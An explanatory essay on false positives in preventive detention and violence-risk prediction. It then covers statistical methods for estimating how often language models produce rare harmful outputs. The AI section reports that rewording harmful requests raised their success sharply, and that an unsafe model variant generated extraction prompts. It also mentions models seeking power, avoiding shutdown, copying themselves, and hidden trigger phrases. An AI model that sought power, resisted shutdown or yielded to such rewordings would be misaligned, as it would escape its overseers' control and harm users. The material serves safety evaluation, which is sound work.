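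The 91% in the top row comes from the English jurist William Blackstone's eighteenth-century maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If punishing one innocent person is exactly as bad as acquitting ten guilty ones, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. This threshold reflects how bad each error is relative to the other, but how often courts make each error also depends on who comes to trial.

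All of these ratios apply to people right at the minimum. Most detainees will be above it, so the ratio for everyone detained is lower, sometimes much lower.

### Where judges would draw the line

In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003), Monahan and Silver asked 26 American judges how dangerous someone would have to be before they would order a short commitment to hospital. The judges chose from the MacArthur study's five risk classes, in which 1%, 8%, 26%, 56% and 76% of patients were violent in the 20 weeks after discharge. As a group, they chose the 26% class as the threshold.

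At that minimum, there are nearly three false positives for each true positive. But 348 of the 939 patients in the MacArthur data were in the top three classes, and about 153 of them were violent, so a court that committed all 348 would produce about 1.3 false positives for each true positive.

The 26% figure is imprecise because the judges could not choose anything between 8% and 26%. A judge who would have committed someone at 10% had to pick the same class as one who would have required 25%. The judges also disagreed widely with one another, so whether a patient is detained could depend on which judge hears the case, even when the judges accept the same estimate of the patient's risk.

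The patient in Scurich and John's later experiment also had a 26% risk, and rewording that figure generally changed whether people chose to commit him. Many people apparently have no settled view of how much risk justifies commitment, at least near the level the judges chose.

In *The Case Against Categorical Risk Estimates* (2018), Scurich argued that experts should stop describing people as "high risk" in court. An expert who uses the phrase has decided how much risk counts as high. That decision depends on how one weighs liberty against safety, and psychologists have no special expertise in weighing them.

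### How certain, and certain of what?

American law rarely sets a numerical minimum risk for detention, but it does specify how strongly the state must prove its case. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a man's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a hospital indefinitely. He accepted that he was mentally ill but denied that there was a substantial basis for thinking him dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must justify such a commitment by "clear and convincing" evidence. This standard is higher than the balance of probabilities used in ordinary civil cases and lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

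The Court described a standard of proof as a way of dividing the risk of error. The two sides share that risk about equally in a dispute over money, while society takes on nearly all of it in a criminal trial. The justices thought that someone facing indefinite confinement should bear less of the risk than the state, but they did not require the criminal standard. They doubted that a state could ever prove dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt, because psychiatrists have to interpret what a patient's history means, whereas a criminal trial is about whether the defendant did something in the past.

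The Court also said that the preference for letting some guilty people go free applies less strongly to commitment, because doctors, relatives and friends can get a mistaken commitment corrected. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a later article on the case, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court was optimistic about later correction. The New York patients whom the state transferred after the *Baxstrom* ruling had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals. Doctors cannot observe that a patient would never have attacked anyone, though they may notice that he has recovered.

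A standard of proof sets how sure the court must be, but not how large the risk must be. Suppose "clear and convincing" means about 75% sure. If the state has to prove that a patient will be violent, his risk must be at least 75%, and at that minimum there is one false positive for every three true positives. If the state only has to prove that his risk is at least 25%, a court that is certain of the evidence could accept three false positives for every true positive. The second rule allows nine times as many false positives per true positive under the same standard of proof.

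A case can meet the strictest standard of proof even when the risk of violence is small. Texas law required prosecutors seeking a death sentence to prove beyond reasonable doubt that there was "a probability" of future violence. Read literally, the law allowed a jury to vote for execution if it was certain that a man had a 20% risk of violence. In a case about sexual offenders, the Arizona Court of Appeals avoided this problem by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt that reoffending was "highly probable", although a related case was still before the state's supreme court.

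Doubts about the evidence should also affect the estimate of risk. Suppose a judge is 75% sure that a man's risk of violence is 40%, and thinks it is 4% otherwise. The judge's overall estimate should be 31%. If detention requires a risk of at least 40%, the judge should release him, even though the state has shown by clear and convincing evidence that he meets that minimum.

The state needs to prove less to detain some people. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the state to indefinitely commit a defendant acquitted by reason of insanity when the evidence of insanity met only the ordinary civil standard. The Court reasoned that proof of a criminal act indicates dangerousness. Jones had tried to steal a jacket, which is weak evidence that someone will be violent.

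### Evidence that is wrong most of the time

In the death penalty case *Barefoot v. Estelle*, two psychiatrists told a Texas jury that Thomas Barefoot would be violent again. Neither had examined him; they answered long hypothetical questions about a man with his record, which included four earlier convictions for nonviolent offenses. One said he could make such predictions with "reasonable psychiatric certainty". The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that the unreliability of long-term predictions was "by now an established fact within the profession", as the ABA Journal later reported.

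The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court did not dispute the evidence that such predictions were wrong two times out of three. It noted that neither Barefoot nor the Association claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". It compared excluding their evidence to trying "to disinvent the wheel", because judges and parole boards constantly have to predict behaviour. It added that the defence could cross-examine the experts and call its own, and the jury could decide whom to believe.

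That answer assumes the defence can explain the error rate. Barefoot's lawyers called no expert, and the only experts his jury heard were the two psychiatrists, who were confident in their predictions.

The figure of two in three means two false positives for each true positive. It came from following people in institutions who had a history of violence and a diagnosis of mental illness for several years. The error rate could have been much lower or higher for a man whose alternative to execution was a long prison sentence, since nobody had established the base rate of serious violence among prisoners like him.

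The Court decided only that the jury could hear the evidence. It left the jury free to act on a one-in-three chance of violence, but did not decide that such a chance is enough for a death sentence. In *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, Perlin (2024) calls the decision the most heavily criticised criminal procedure ruling in modern American history.

### What the state must show besides danger

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law that lets judges jail defendants before trial for being dangerous. The government must have charged the defendant with one of a list of serious crimes, and must show by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people. Six justices concluded that such detention is regulation rather than punishment, and that public safety can sometimes outweigh a defendant's liberty.

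The ruling gives little guidance on how many false positives are acceptable. Salerno and his co-defendant had challenged the law as a whole, so the Court needed to find only that it could be valid for some defendants. Prosecutors also based their case for detaining Salerno on evidence about him in particular, not on a risk score he shared with hundreds of other people. They described him as the boss of a Mafia family and offered witnesses to two murder conspiracies.

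Justice Marshall, in dissent, imagined a law that confined unemployed people to their homes from dusk to dawn because they commit a large share of violent crime. By the majority's reasoning, Congress could pass this law because it would be meant to prevent crime, which is a legitimate aim, and not to punish. The majority could reply that its ruling covers only people facing serious charges, but Marshall objected that the law still presumes those people innocent of the charges.

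Ten years later, in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Kansas to keep a man in custody after his prison sentence for molesting children. The Court said it had generally upheld commitment laws that require both danger and something else, such as a mental illness or "mental abnormality" that makes it hard for people to control themselves. A later case, *Kansas v. Crane*, required proof of serious difficulty in controlling behaviour. The reason, which the California Supreme Court quotes in *People v. Williams (Robert)*, is that a state has to distinguish such a person from "the dangerous but typical recidivist", whom it must release when his sentence ends.

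These extra requirements limit who can be detained, but they don't limit false positives. A man may have great difficulty controlling himself and still have only a 10% chance of offending. In a case about extending the detention of young offenders, the California Supreme Court held that the constitution does not require a separate finding of "a serious and well-founded risk". It was enough that a disorder made the person physically dangerous and seriously impaired their self-control.

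### How likely is "likely"?

Laws on sexual offenders come closest to stating a minimum risk, because they usually require that the person be "likely" to offend again. Twenty American states have such laws, according to Lave and Zimring's *Assessing Real Risks of Sexually Violent Predators*. Most of the people these laws affect have convictions, although the ACLU pointed out in its *Hendricks* brief that Kansas sometimes required only a charge.

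In everyday speech "likely" often means more than 50%, which would allow at most one false positive for each true positive at the threshold. The California Supreme Court chose a lower standard in *People v. Superior Court (Ghilotti)* in 2002. A person meets it if he presents a "substantial danger", meaning a serious and well-founded risk, which need not exceed 50%. The court later gave "likely" essentially the same meaning at the commitment trial itself in *People v. Roberge*.

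Before the *Ghilotti* ruling, Monahan objected to a "more likely than not" rule in the Los Angeles Times (2002) because a court would have to release someone with a 49% chance of committing a violent act. The law professor David Faigman told the newspaper that a "significant" danger was also a problematic standard because it could mean 25% or 45%. Both were right, since any cut-off produces hard cases just below it and a vague one lets each court choose its own. Among people exactly at the threshold, a 45% minimum allows about 1.2 false positives per true positive, and a 25% minimum allows 3.

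Jurors seem to accept a low probability of reoffending as grounds for detention. In *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues questioned 153 people who had just served on juries in 14 commitment hearings. Of these, 81.7% said that a 15% chance of reoffending made an offender "likely" to reoffend, and 53.6% said the same of a 1% chance. If everyone detained had a 1% chance, a state would detain 99 people who would not reoffend for each one who would. The jurors answered after reaching their verdicts, so some may have stretched the word to fit their decision. They may also have been thinking about how terrible the crime would be, which can be a good reason to act on a small risk but does not make the crime likely.

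Lave and Zimring also describe a California study of men who were held under the state's law and then released without treatment. Only 6.5% were arrested for a new sexual offence within 4.8 years, or about one man in 15. Arrests miss many sexual offences, and the men courts released may have been less dangerous than those they kept. Even if the true rate were three times as high, it would be below 20%.

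### The new criteria in England and Wales

English law does not set an acceptable number of false positives. Under the original wording of the Mental Health Act 1983, professionals could detain a patient if treatment was necessary for the patient's health or safety or to protect other people, and could not be provided without detention. The Mental Health Act 2025 makes the test stricter. Professionals must conclude that "serious harm may be caused" to the patient or someone else, and that detention is justified given the nature, degree and likelihood of the harm and how soon it would occur. Treatment must also offer a reasonable prospect of benefit.

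Ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages, which they expect to take about ten years, and the old criteria apply until the new ones take effect. The changes mainly concern civil patients. A judge who adds a restriction order to an offender's hospital order must still decide whether the public needs protection from serious harm.

"May be caused" is a low threshold by itself. Requiring professionals to consider likelihood, severity and timing together is the more useful change. A patient with a 20% risk of violence over ten years might have a risk well below 1% over the next month. Under the new wording, it would be hard to justify admitting him this week based on the ten-year figure. But the Act sets no minimum likelihood of serious harm, so two careful teams could still accept very different numbers of false positives.

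### A violence flag at the bail hearing

The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool that the Arnold Foundation developed for American courts, shows how these choices work. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record to produce two scores, for the risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. For example, a current violent charge adds two points towards the flag, and an earlier conviction adds one. Anyone with at least four of the seven possible points gets the flag.

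In 2019 the researchers Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and Colin Doyle wrote in the *New York Times* that 92% of the people flagged were not arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial. The flag therefore had a PPV of about 8%. If judges jailed everyone flagged, then for every person who would have been arrested for a violent crime, they would also detain 11 or 12 who would not.

The 8% rate may understate how dangerous flagged defendants are, because it covers only those whom judges released, and judges may have jailed the most dangerous. If judges had jailed half of the flagged defendants, and those people were twice as dangerous as the rest, the rate for the whole group would be 12%, which still means about seven false positives for each true positive. Including unreported violence would raise the rate further, while excluding arrests of innocent people would lower it.

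A flag can help a judge choose between ordinary release and closer supervision, but it is much weaker support for jail. An 8% risk is less than a third of the 26% threshold that judges in Monahan and Silver's study chose for a short stay in hospital, and a word like "flag" doesn't show that difference.

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to find out how high the risk of a crime must be to justify jailing someone to prevent it. They asked people to choose between spending various periods in jail and being the victim of various crimes. If someone considers three months in jail half as bad as being robbed, then jailing a person for three months to prevent a robbery does more good than harm only when the risk of robbery is above 50%. If they consider the two equally bad, jailing the person would not do more good than harm even if the robbery were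 certain. People considered short periods in jail so harmful that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing tool could identify defendants dangerous enough to detain.

The survey's method counts the harm of jail in full even for defendants who would have committed a crime if released, because the law does not allow punishment before trial. Someone who thinks a future robber's suffering matters less than a victim's would accept detention at a lower risk of crime. The survey also leaves out the fear a crime causes other people and the harm jail does to a defendant's children.

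### Is risk ever enough on its own?

Some philosophers and lawyers think that no amount of risk justifies detaining someone unless that person has also done something to lose the right to be left alone.

In *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981), a report for a British working party, Jean Floud and Warren Young argued that everyone is entitled to a presumption of harmlessness, much like the presumption of innocence. In their view, people lose it by doing or attempting grave harm, and the state may then shift some of the risk from possible victims to the offender by holding him longer than his crime alone would deserve. The criminologist Nigel Walker reached a similar conclusion from the error rates. According to Roychowdhury and Adshead, he suggested that detaining false positives may be defensible only to prevent a kind of harm that the person has already caused.

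Floud and Young also denied that a false positive is like an innocent person in prison. In their view, a man with a 40% risk is dangerous whether or not he would have attacked anyone. That argument defends the court's estimate of his risk, but he has still lost years of freedom. Anthony Bottoms and Roger Brownsword replied that an offender who has served his deserved sentence has a right to release, which only a "vivid danger" can override. Whether a danger is vivid depends on how serious, immediate and certain the harm is. Under this test, many offenders who had lost Floud and Young's presumption of harmlessness would be released.

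In *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003), the American law professor Christopher Slobogin argued that the state may detain some people without a conviction, but should need stronger proof of danger for longer or harsher confinement. He would limit this detention to people whom the threat of punishment cannot deter, such as someone too psychotic to understand that he is committing a crime, or an attacker who is willing to die. The state should rely on the threat of punishment for everyone else, because this treats them as capable of choosing to obey the law. This limit would exclude most ordinary defendants and many sexual offenders. But courts would have to judge who can be deterred as well as who is dangerous, and they would make errors about both.

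In *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), Sandra Mayson compared a defendant awaiting trial with a neighbour who poses the same risk but faces no charge. She argued that if the state may not lock up the neighbour, it may not lock up the defendant for dangerousness either. The arrest may be evidence that he is dangerous, but the risk estimate already includes it. Mayson's principle permits detention only if the state sets a minimum risk that it would be willing to apply to everyone. Defenders of *Salerno* can reply that a court already has some authority over a defendant, since it must make sure that he comes to trial and does not threaten witnesses. That authority supports detention to protect the trial, but it is less clear why it would support detention to prevent an unrelated assault.

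People who accept detention for risk alone often compare it with quarantine. A person with a dangerous infection has done nothing wrong, yet most people agree that the state may isolate him. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman used the comparison in 1979 to defend detaining dangerous people, and Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso have since built a wider theory of criminal justice on it. They argue that the state must use the least restrictive measure that works and make confinement as comfortable as it can. The *Hendricks* ruling also cites a public health case, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, but Jacobson faced a five-dollar fine for refusing a smallpox vaccination, not indefinite confinement.

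Critics of comparing preventive detention to quarantine point out that a carrier can infect people without choosing to, whereas a man rated dangerous by a tool can still decide not to attack anyone. Confining him as a hazard means assuming that he will choose to attack. This objection is weaker for someone who cannot control his actions because of illness, which may be why courts put so much weight on control.

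The error rate alone does not invalidate the comparison between preventive detention and quarantine, because quarantine also confines many people who are not infected. If one in ten people exposed to a disease has caught it, quarantining all of them produces nine false positives for each true positive. The main difference is the length of confinement. In a two-week quarantine, those nine people would lose a total of 126 days of freedom. Nine harmless patients detained for six months would lose about 1,640 days, and there may be no test at the end to show that they are safe.

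Differences in consent undermine other medical comparisons. Roychowdhury and Adshead cite a figure of 53 bypass operations to prevent one death from heart disease over five years. With a base rate of 10%, a hospital using the VRAG would need to detain only five people to prevent one from being violent. Detention looks far more efficient on those numbers, but heart patients choose the operation for their own benefit, and a doctor may not lock up a competent patient who refuses it.

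### Errors that a board never sees

A parole board can see its missed cases but not its false positives, so experience tends to lower the minimum risk at which it detains people. If it releases 100 men who each have a 10% risk of violence, about ten will attack someone, and the board will see which detentions would have prevented the attacks. If it detains all 100, it will never learn which 90 or so would have been harmless.

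Authorities could partly correct this by counting how many of the people they release just below the minimum are later violent. If a board releases men it thinks have a 20% to 25% risk, and only 5% of them are violent, it is probably also overestimating the risk of men just above the minimum. The board would have to allow for any supervision that made the released men safer.

Differences between decision-makers can also reveal hidden false positives. Some American courts assign bail cases to judges roughly at random, and economists have used this to estimate the effects of detention. Suppose a strict judge jails 40 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one jails 20 of every 100 similar ones. If the lenient judge's defendants commit one more violent crime per 100 cases, the strict judge's 20 extra detentions prevented one crime. If each offender commits only one, 19 of the 20 were false positives.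 Nobody could identify those 19, but the public could at least debate whether preventing one violent crime justified detaining 20 more people.

### Unequal errors between groups

The false positives may also fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that for any group,

false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

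The formula follows from the definitions. The base rate times the sensitivity gives the true positives as a share of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV gives the false positives as a share of the group. Dividing by one minus the base rate gives them as a share of the people who will not be violent, which is the false-positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ unless the tool produces no false positives.

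The next table shows two groups of 1,000 people and a tool with a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 50% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 15% |
| Violent people flagged | 180 | 90 |
| False positives | 180 | 90 |
| People who will not be violent | 700 | 850 |
| False-positive rate | 26% | 11% |

Half of the people flagged in each group will be violent, but a harmless member of group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of group B.

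This conflict was central to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending of any kind. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The tool's makers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among the Black defendants.

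A court could equalise the false-positive rates by using a higher cut-off for group A. It would then release some members of group A while detaining members of group B with the same estimated risk. It would also miss more of the violence committed by members of group A, whose victims may belong to the same community. Removing race from the tool would not solve the problem either, because age, earlier arrests and other items can differ between groups. States must still avoid using race directly. Monahan (2006), in *A Jurisprudence of Risk Assessment*, describes how Texas conceded error after prosecutors used a defendant's ethnicity as evidence that he would be dangerous.

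The same arithmetic applies to men and women. Among the discharged Danish patients, 17.9% of men and 3.5% of women committed a violent crime within ten years. A tool with a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 40% for both sexes would flag about 20% of the men who would not be violent and 3% of the women who would not be. Many people would find that gap easier to accept than one between racial groups, perhaps because they trust that the difference in violence is real.

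Arrest records may not be a reliable basis for comparing violence between racial groups. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, the measured base rate will exaggerate that group's violence, and some of its apparent true positives will be people whom police would not have arrested had they belonged to another group. Mayson argued in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that changing the algorithm cannot remove this problem, because any prediction projects past inequalities into the future. She suggested that courts could instead respond to high scores with support, such as help with treatment or transport to court. A false positive would then do the person far less harm than jail would.

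## Can repeated sampling measure how often an AI system does something rare and harmful?

An evaluator can run an AI model thousands of times from exactly the same starting point and count how often it does something harmful, which gives an estimate of that model's own rate. A parole board has to estimate a prisoner's risk from people who resemble him, because he lives through the year after his release only once.

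This changes the statistical task from deciding which of many prisoners are dangerous, as a board must, to estimating how often one system fails. Multiplying that rate by the number of times people will use the system gives the expected number of failures, without anyone having to predict which uses will go wrong. Rarity is still a problem, because rarer failures take more runs to observe even once.

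### The same request, 10,000 times

A language model can answer the same request in different ways because it picks each token, a small piece of text, at random, using probabilities it calculates from the text so far. The elicitation probability of a request is the chance that a sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. A request that the model nearly always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

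For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small language models 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's training to refuse. The researchers first generated one answer to each request by choosing the most likely token at every step. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had another model judge which were harmful.

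| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Testing only one answer per request would have made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe, and would have missed most of the requests that could produce harm. But the right-hand column overstates the danger in ordinary use, because it counts a request even if the model refused it 9,999 times. To predict how much harm a model will do, an evaluator needs to know how often each request produces a harmful answer and roughly how often people will make that request.

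### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose an evaluator runs a model n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that

failure rate ≤ 3 ÷ n

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call bounds of this kind classical and cite a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The next table applies the rule to a system that people will use a billion times.

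| Clean test runs | Highest rate the record allows | Expected failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate could be far below these limits, or zero. But to be 95% confident that the expected number of failures in deployment is at most one, a developer needs about three times as many failure-free test runs as the system will have uses. If one of the n runs fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n. If the developer then retrains the model, they must start the count again, because the earlier runs tested a different model.

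Very small rates matter in popular AI systems because so many people use them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs in one in a million messages would appear about 2,500 times a day.

Even so, the evaluator is much better placed than a clinician. Ryan and colleagues assumed that 1 in 10,000 treated patients with schizophrenia commits a homicide each year. If an AI model failed in 1 of every 10,000 runs, an evaluator who did 30,000 runs would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A clinician who watches one such patient for a year and sees no homicide has learned almost nothing, because there was already a 99.99% chance of that outcome.

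### A rate for which requests?

The base rate of violence depends on the act, the group and the period, and an AI model's failure rate similarly depends on the behaviour, the mix of requests and the number of uses. The mix can matter a great deal, even when requests differ only in wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

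One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B had an elicitation probability of about 1 in 8 million for the original wording, and 28% for the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". If 1 in 1,000 people who wanted this information used that rewording, the overall rate would be about 1 in 3,600. An evaluator who tested only the original wording would underestimate that rate about 2,000-fold, however many times they ran it.

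Evaluators therefore have to sample requests as well as answers. A test set of 1,000 requests will probably not include a wording that only one user in 100,000 would choose, but a system with millions of users will receive it many times.

### Forecasting from the worst requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate how bad those missing requests will be. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested. Their method relies on a pattern in the elicitation probabilities of the worst requests in a test. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches, so it rises as n grows. They found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by about the same proportion each time n increases tenfold.

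Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be 4.5 for the worst request in 10,000 (a probability of about 1 in 32,000) and about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000 (about 1 in 2,400). The evaluator has forecast a substantial risk from 100,000 requests after testing 1,000 and seeing no harmful answers.

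To apply this to real data, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Plotting the highest scores against log n turns the pattern into a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests expected in deployment. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

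The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 requests designed to extract information about making or handling the substance. Jones and colleagues used small sets of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger sets. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

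Across all test sizes, including tests with only 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were off by no more than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000 or so, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the ten worst, gave forecasts that were too low about twice as often.

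Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. Researchers can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers, but it excludes answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked for a key ingredient or step. Their forecasts were right three-quarters of the time about whether any request would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

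They also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They asked the model multiple-choice questions while varying its system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives a model). Their forecasts of the highest probability that any prompt would produce were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

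A line fitted to the ten worst test requests can only extend a pattern that those requests already show. If a secret phrase made a model misbehave and none of the test requests contained it, the ten worst would not reveal the danger. Jones and colleagues also assume that test requests resemble deployment requests, and they checked their forecasts only for sets up to 1,000 times as large as the test. A forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would extend the line 1,000 times further than the largest forecast they checked.

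### Sampling from a less safe version

Forecasting the worst requests still requires an elicitation probability for each one, and measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of answers. Importance sampling reduces that number. The evaluator makes a less safe version of the model, samples answers from it, and then corrects for the change by giving each harmful answer a weight:

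weight = chance that the original model writes this answer ÷ chance that the altered version writes it

The estimated rate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of answers sampled. Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully 1 time in 10,000 and the altered version does so 1 time in 10. If the alteration makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, each one has a weight of 1/1,000. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 will be harmful, with a total weight of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate, 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who sampled 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

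Angell and colleagues made the altered version by adding a pattern to the model's internal signals that pushes it towards unsafe answers. They limited how far it departed from the original model by blending the two, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for estimating rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts.

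Evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to use this method, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial systems. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. They describe how to extend the method to longer conversations but have not yet shown that this works.

A more serious problem arises when the model can fail in several ways. Suppose it can reach a harmful result by two routes, each with a probability of one in a million. The altered version takes the first route 1 time in 10 but the second only 1 time in 10 million. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers will see about 100 failures by the first route and almost certainly none by the second, and will estimate the rate at about one in a million, half the true figure. In about one in 10,000 such tests, an answer will take the second route. Its weight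 will be 10, which raises the estimate to about 1%, or 5,000 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over a vast number of tests, but nearly every individual test gives about half of it.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this while studying much rarer events. They train the altered version by gradually changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to push it towards the event. During this training, they monitor how unequal the sampling weights become and hold the training back if a few answers start to dominate. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they do not need examples of the event to begin with.

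They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. One family of events depended on whether certain tokens appeared, and had probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. For these events, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. Once trained, it needed only 128 answers per estimate on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. For events rarer than one in 10 million, about 95% of those estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

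That is impressive accuracy for so few answers, but the range is still wide for deciding whether to release a system. If the estimate is one in 100 million, the expected number of failures in a billion uses could be anywhere from less than one to about 160. The larger of the two models Yang and colleagues tested has only 2.6 billion parameters, and checking for a token is much easier than checking for a harmful plan.

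### Splitting a rare event into steps

Another approach keeps the original model and breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. A failure with a probability of one in a million might require a run to get through six stages in order, with a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each. The evaluator estimates each of these conditional probabilities from, say, 1,000 runs and multiplies them together. That takes 6,000 runs, whereas plain sampling would need several million to see a handful of failures. Statisticians call this splitting, because the evaluator copies the runs that get furthest and continues each copy separately.

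Liu and colleagues apply a form of splitting to answers as the model writes them. They pause many answers at fixed points and use signals inside the model to group them by how likely they seem to end in harm. They then copy answers in the small, worrying groups and drop some from the large, harmless ones. To keep the probabilities correct, they divide each group's total weight evenly among the answers now in it. If a group with a total weight of 1/1,000 now contains ten answers, each gets a weight of 1/10,000.

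The original model writes every token, so the estimate is correct on average no matter how the evaluator forms the groups, though poor groups make it less precise. Liu and colleagues report that the method is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on several safety tasks, with both small and large models. The evaluator can also reuse the same answers if the definition of harm changes, whereas a version of the model altered to produce one kind of harm may rarely produce another.

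An estimate that is correct on average can still be zero almost every time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes this problem in earlier importance sampling methods that search for inputs likely to trigger the event. For the rarest events, the search often finds no such input and the method returns an estimate of zero, which an evaluator could easily mistake for evidence that the event never happens.

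Parulekar and Liu instead apply splitting to the model's internal signals, which vary smoothly and are easier to search than text. This produces fewer estimates of zero, but it requires approximating which signals normally occur, and errors in that approximation bias the result. They tested the method on models with one, two and four layers (large models have dozens), for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

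Which method did best depended on how errors were scored. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat its strongest rival on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When it penalised underestimates much more heavily, the rival could do better, because it tended to overestimate. A developer faces a similar choice to a parole board setting a threshold probability. A developer who underestimates the rate could release a dangerous system, and one who overestimates it could keep a safe system from people who would benefit.

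Outsiders can use splitting too, because the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme replies, makes small changes to them, and repeats. Eshra and colleagues could estimate the probability of a rare behaviour with as few as 200 evaluations, and they tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as well as ten whose weights are public. But the behaviour they measured in the commercial models was writing excessively long replies, which wastes money and does little other harm. The method also creates its prompts by using another model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into text, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

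### Tasks with several stages

Some dangerous tasks already come in stages. To run copies of itself, for example, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) might first have to set up a server, install software and obtain money. Evaluators can prepare a computer as it would look at the start of each stage and test the agent from there. In these tests the harmful event is the agent's success, so a clean record means it failed every time.

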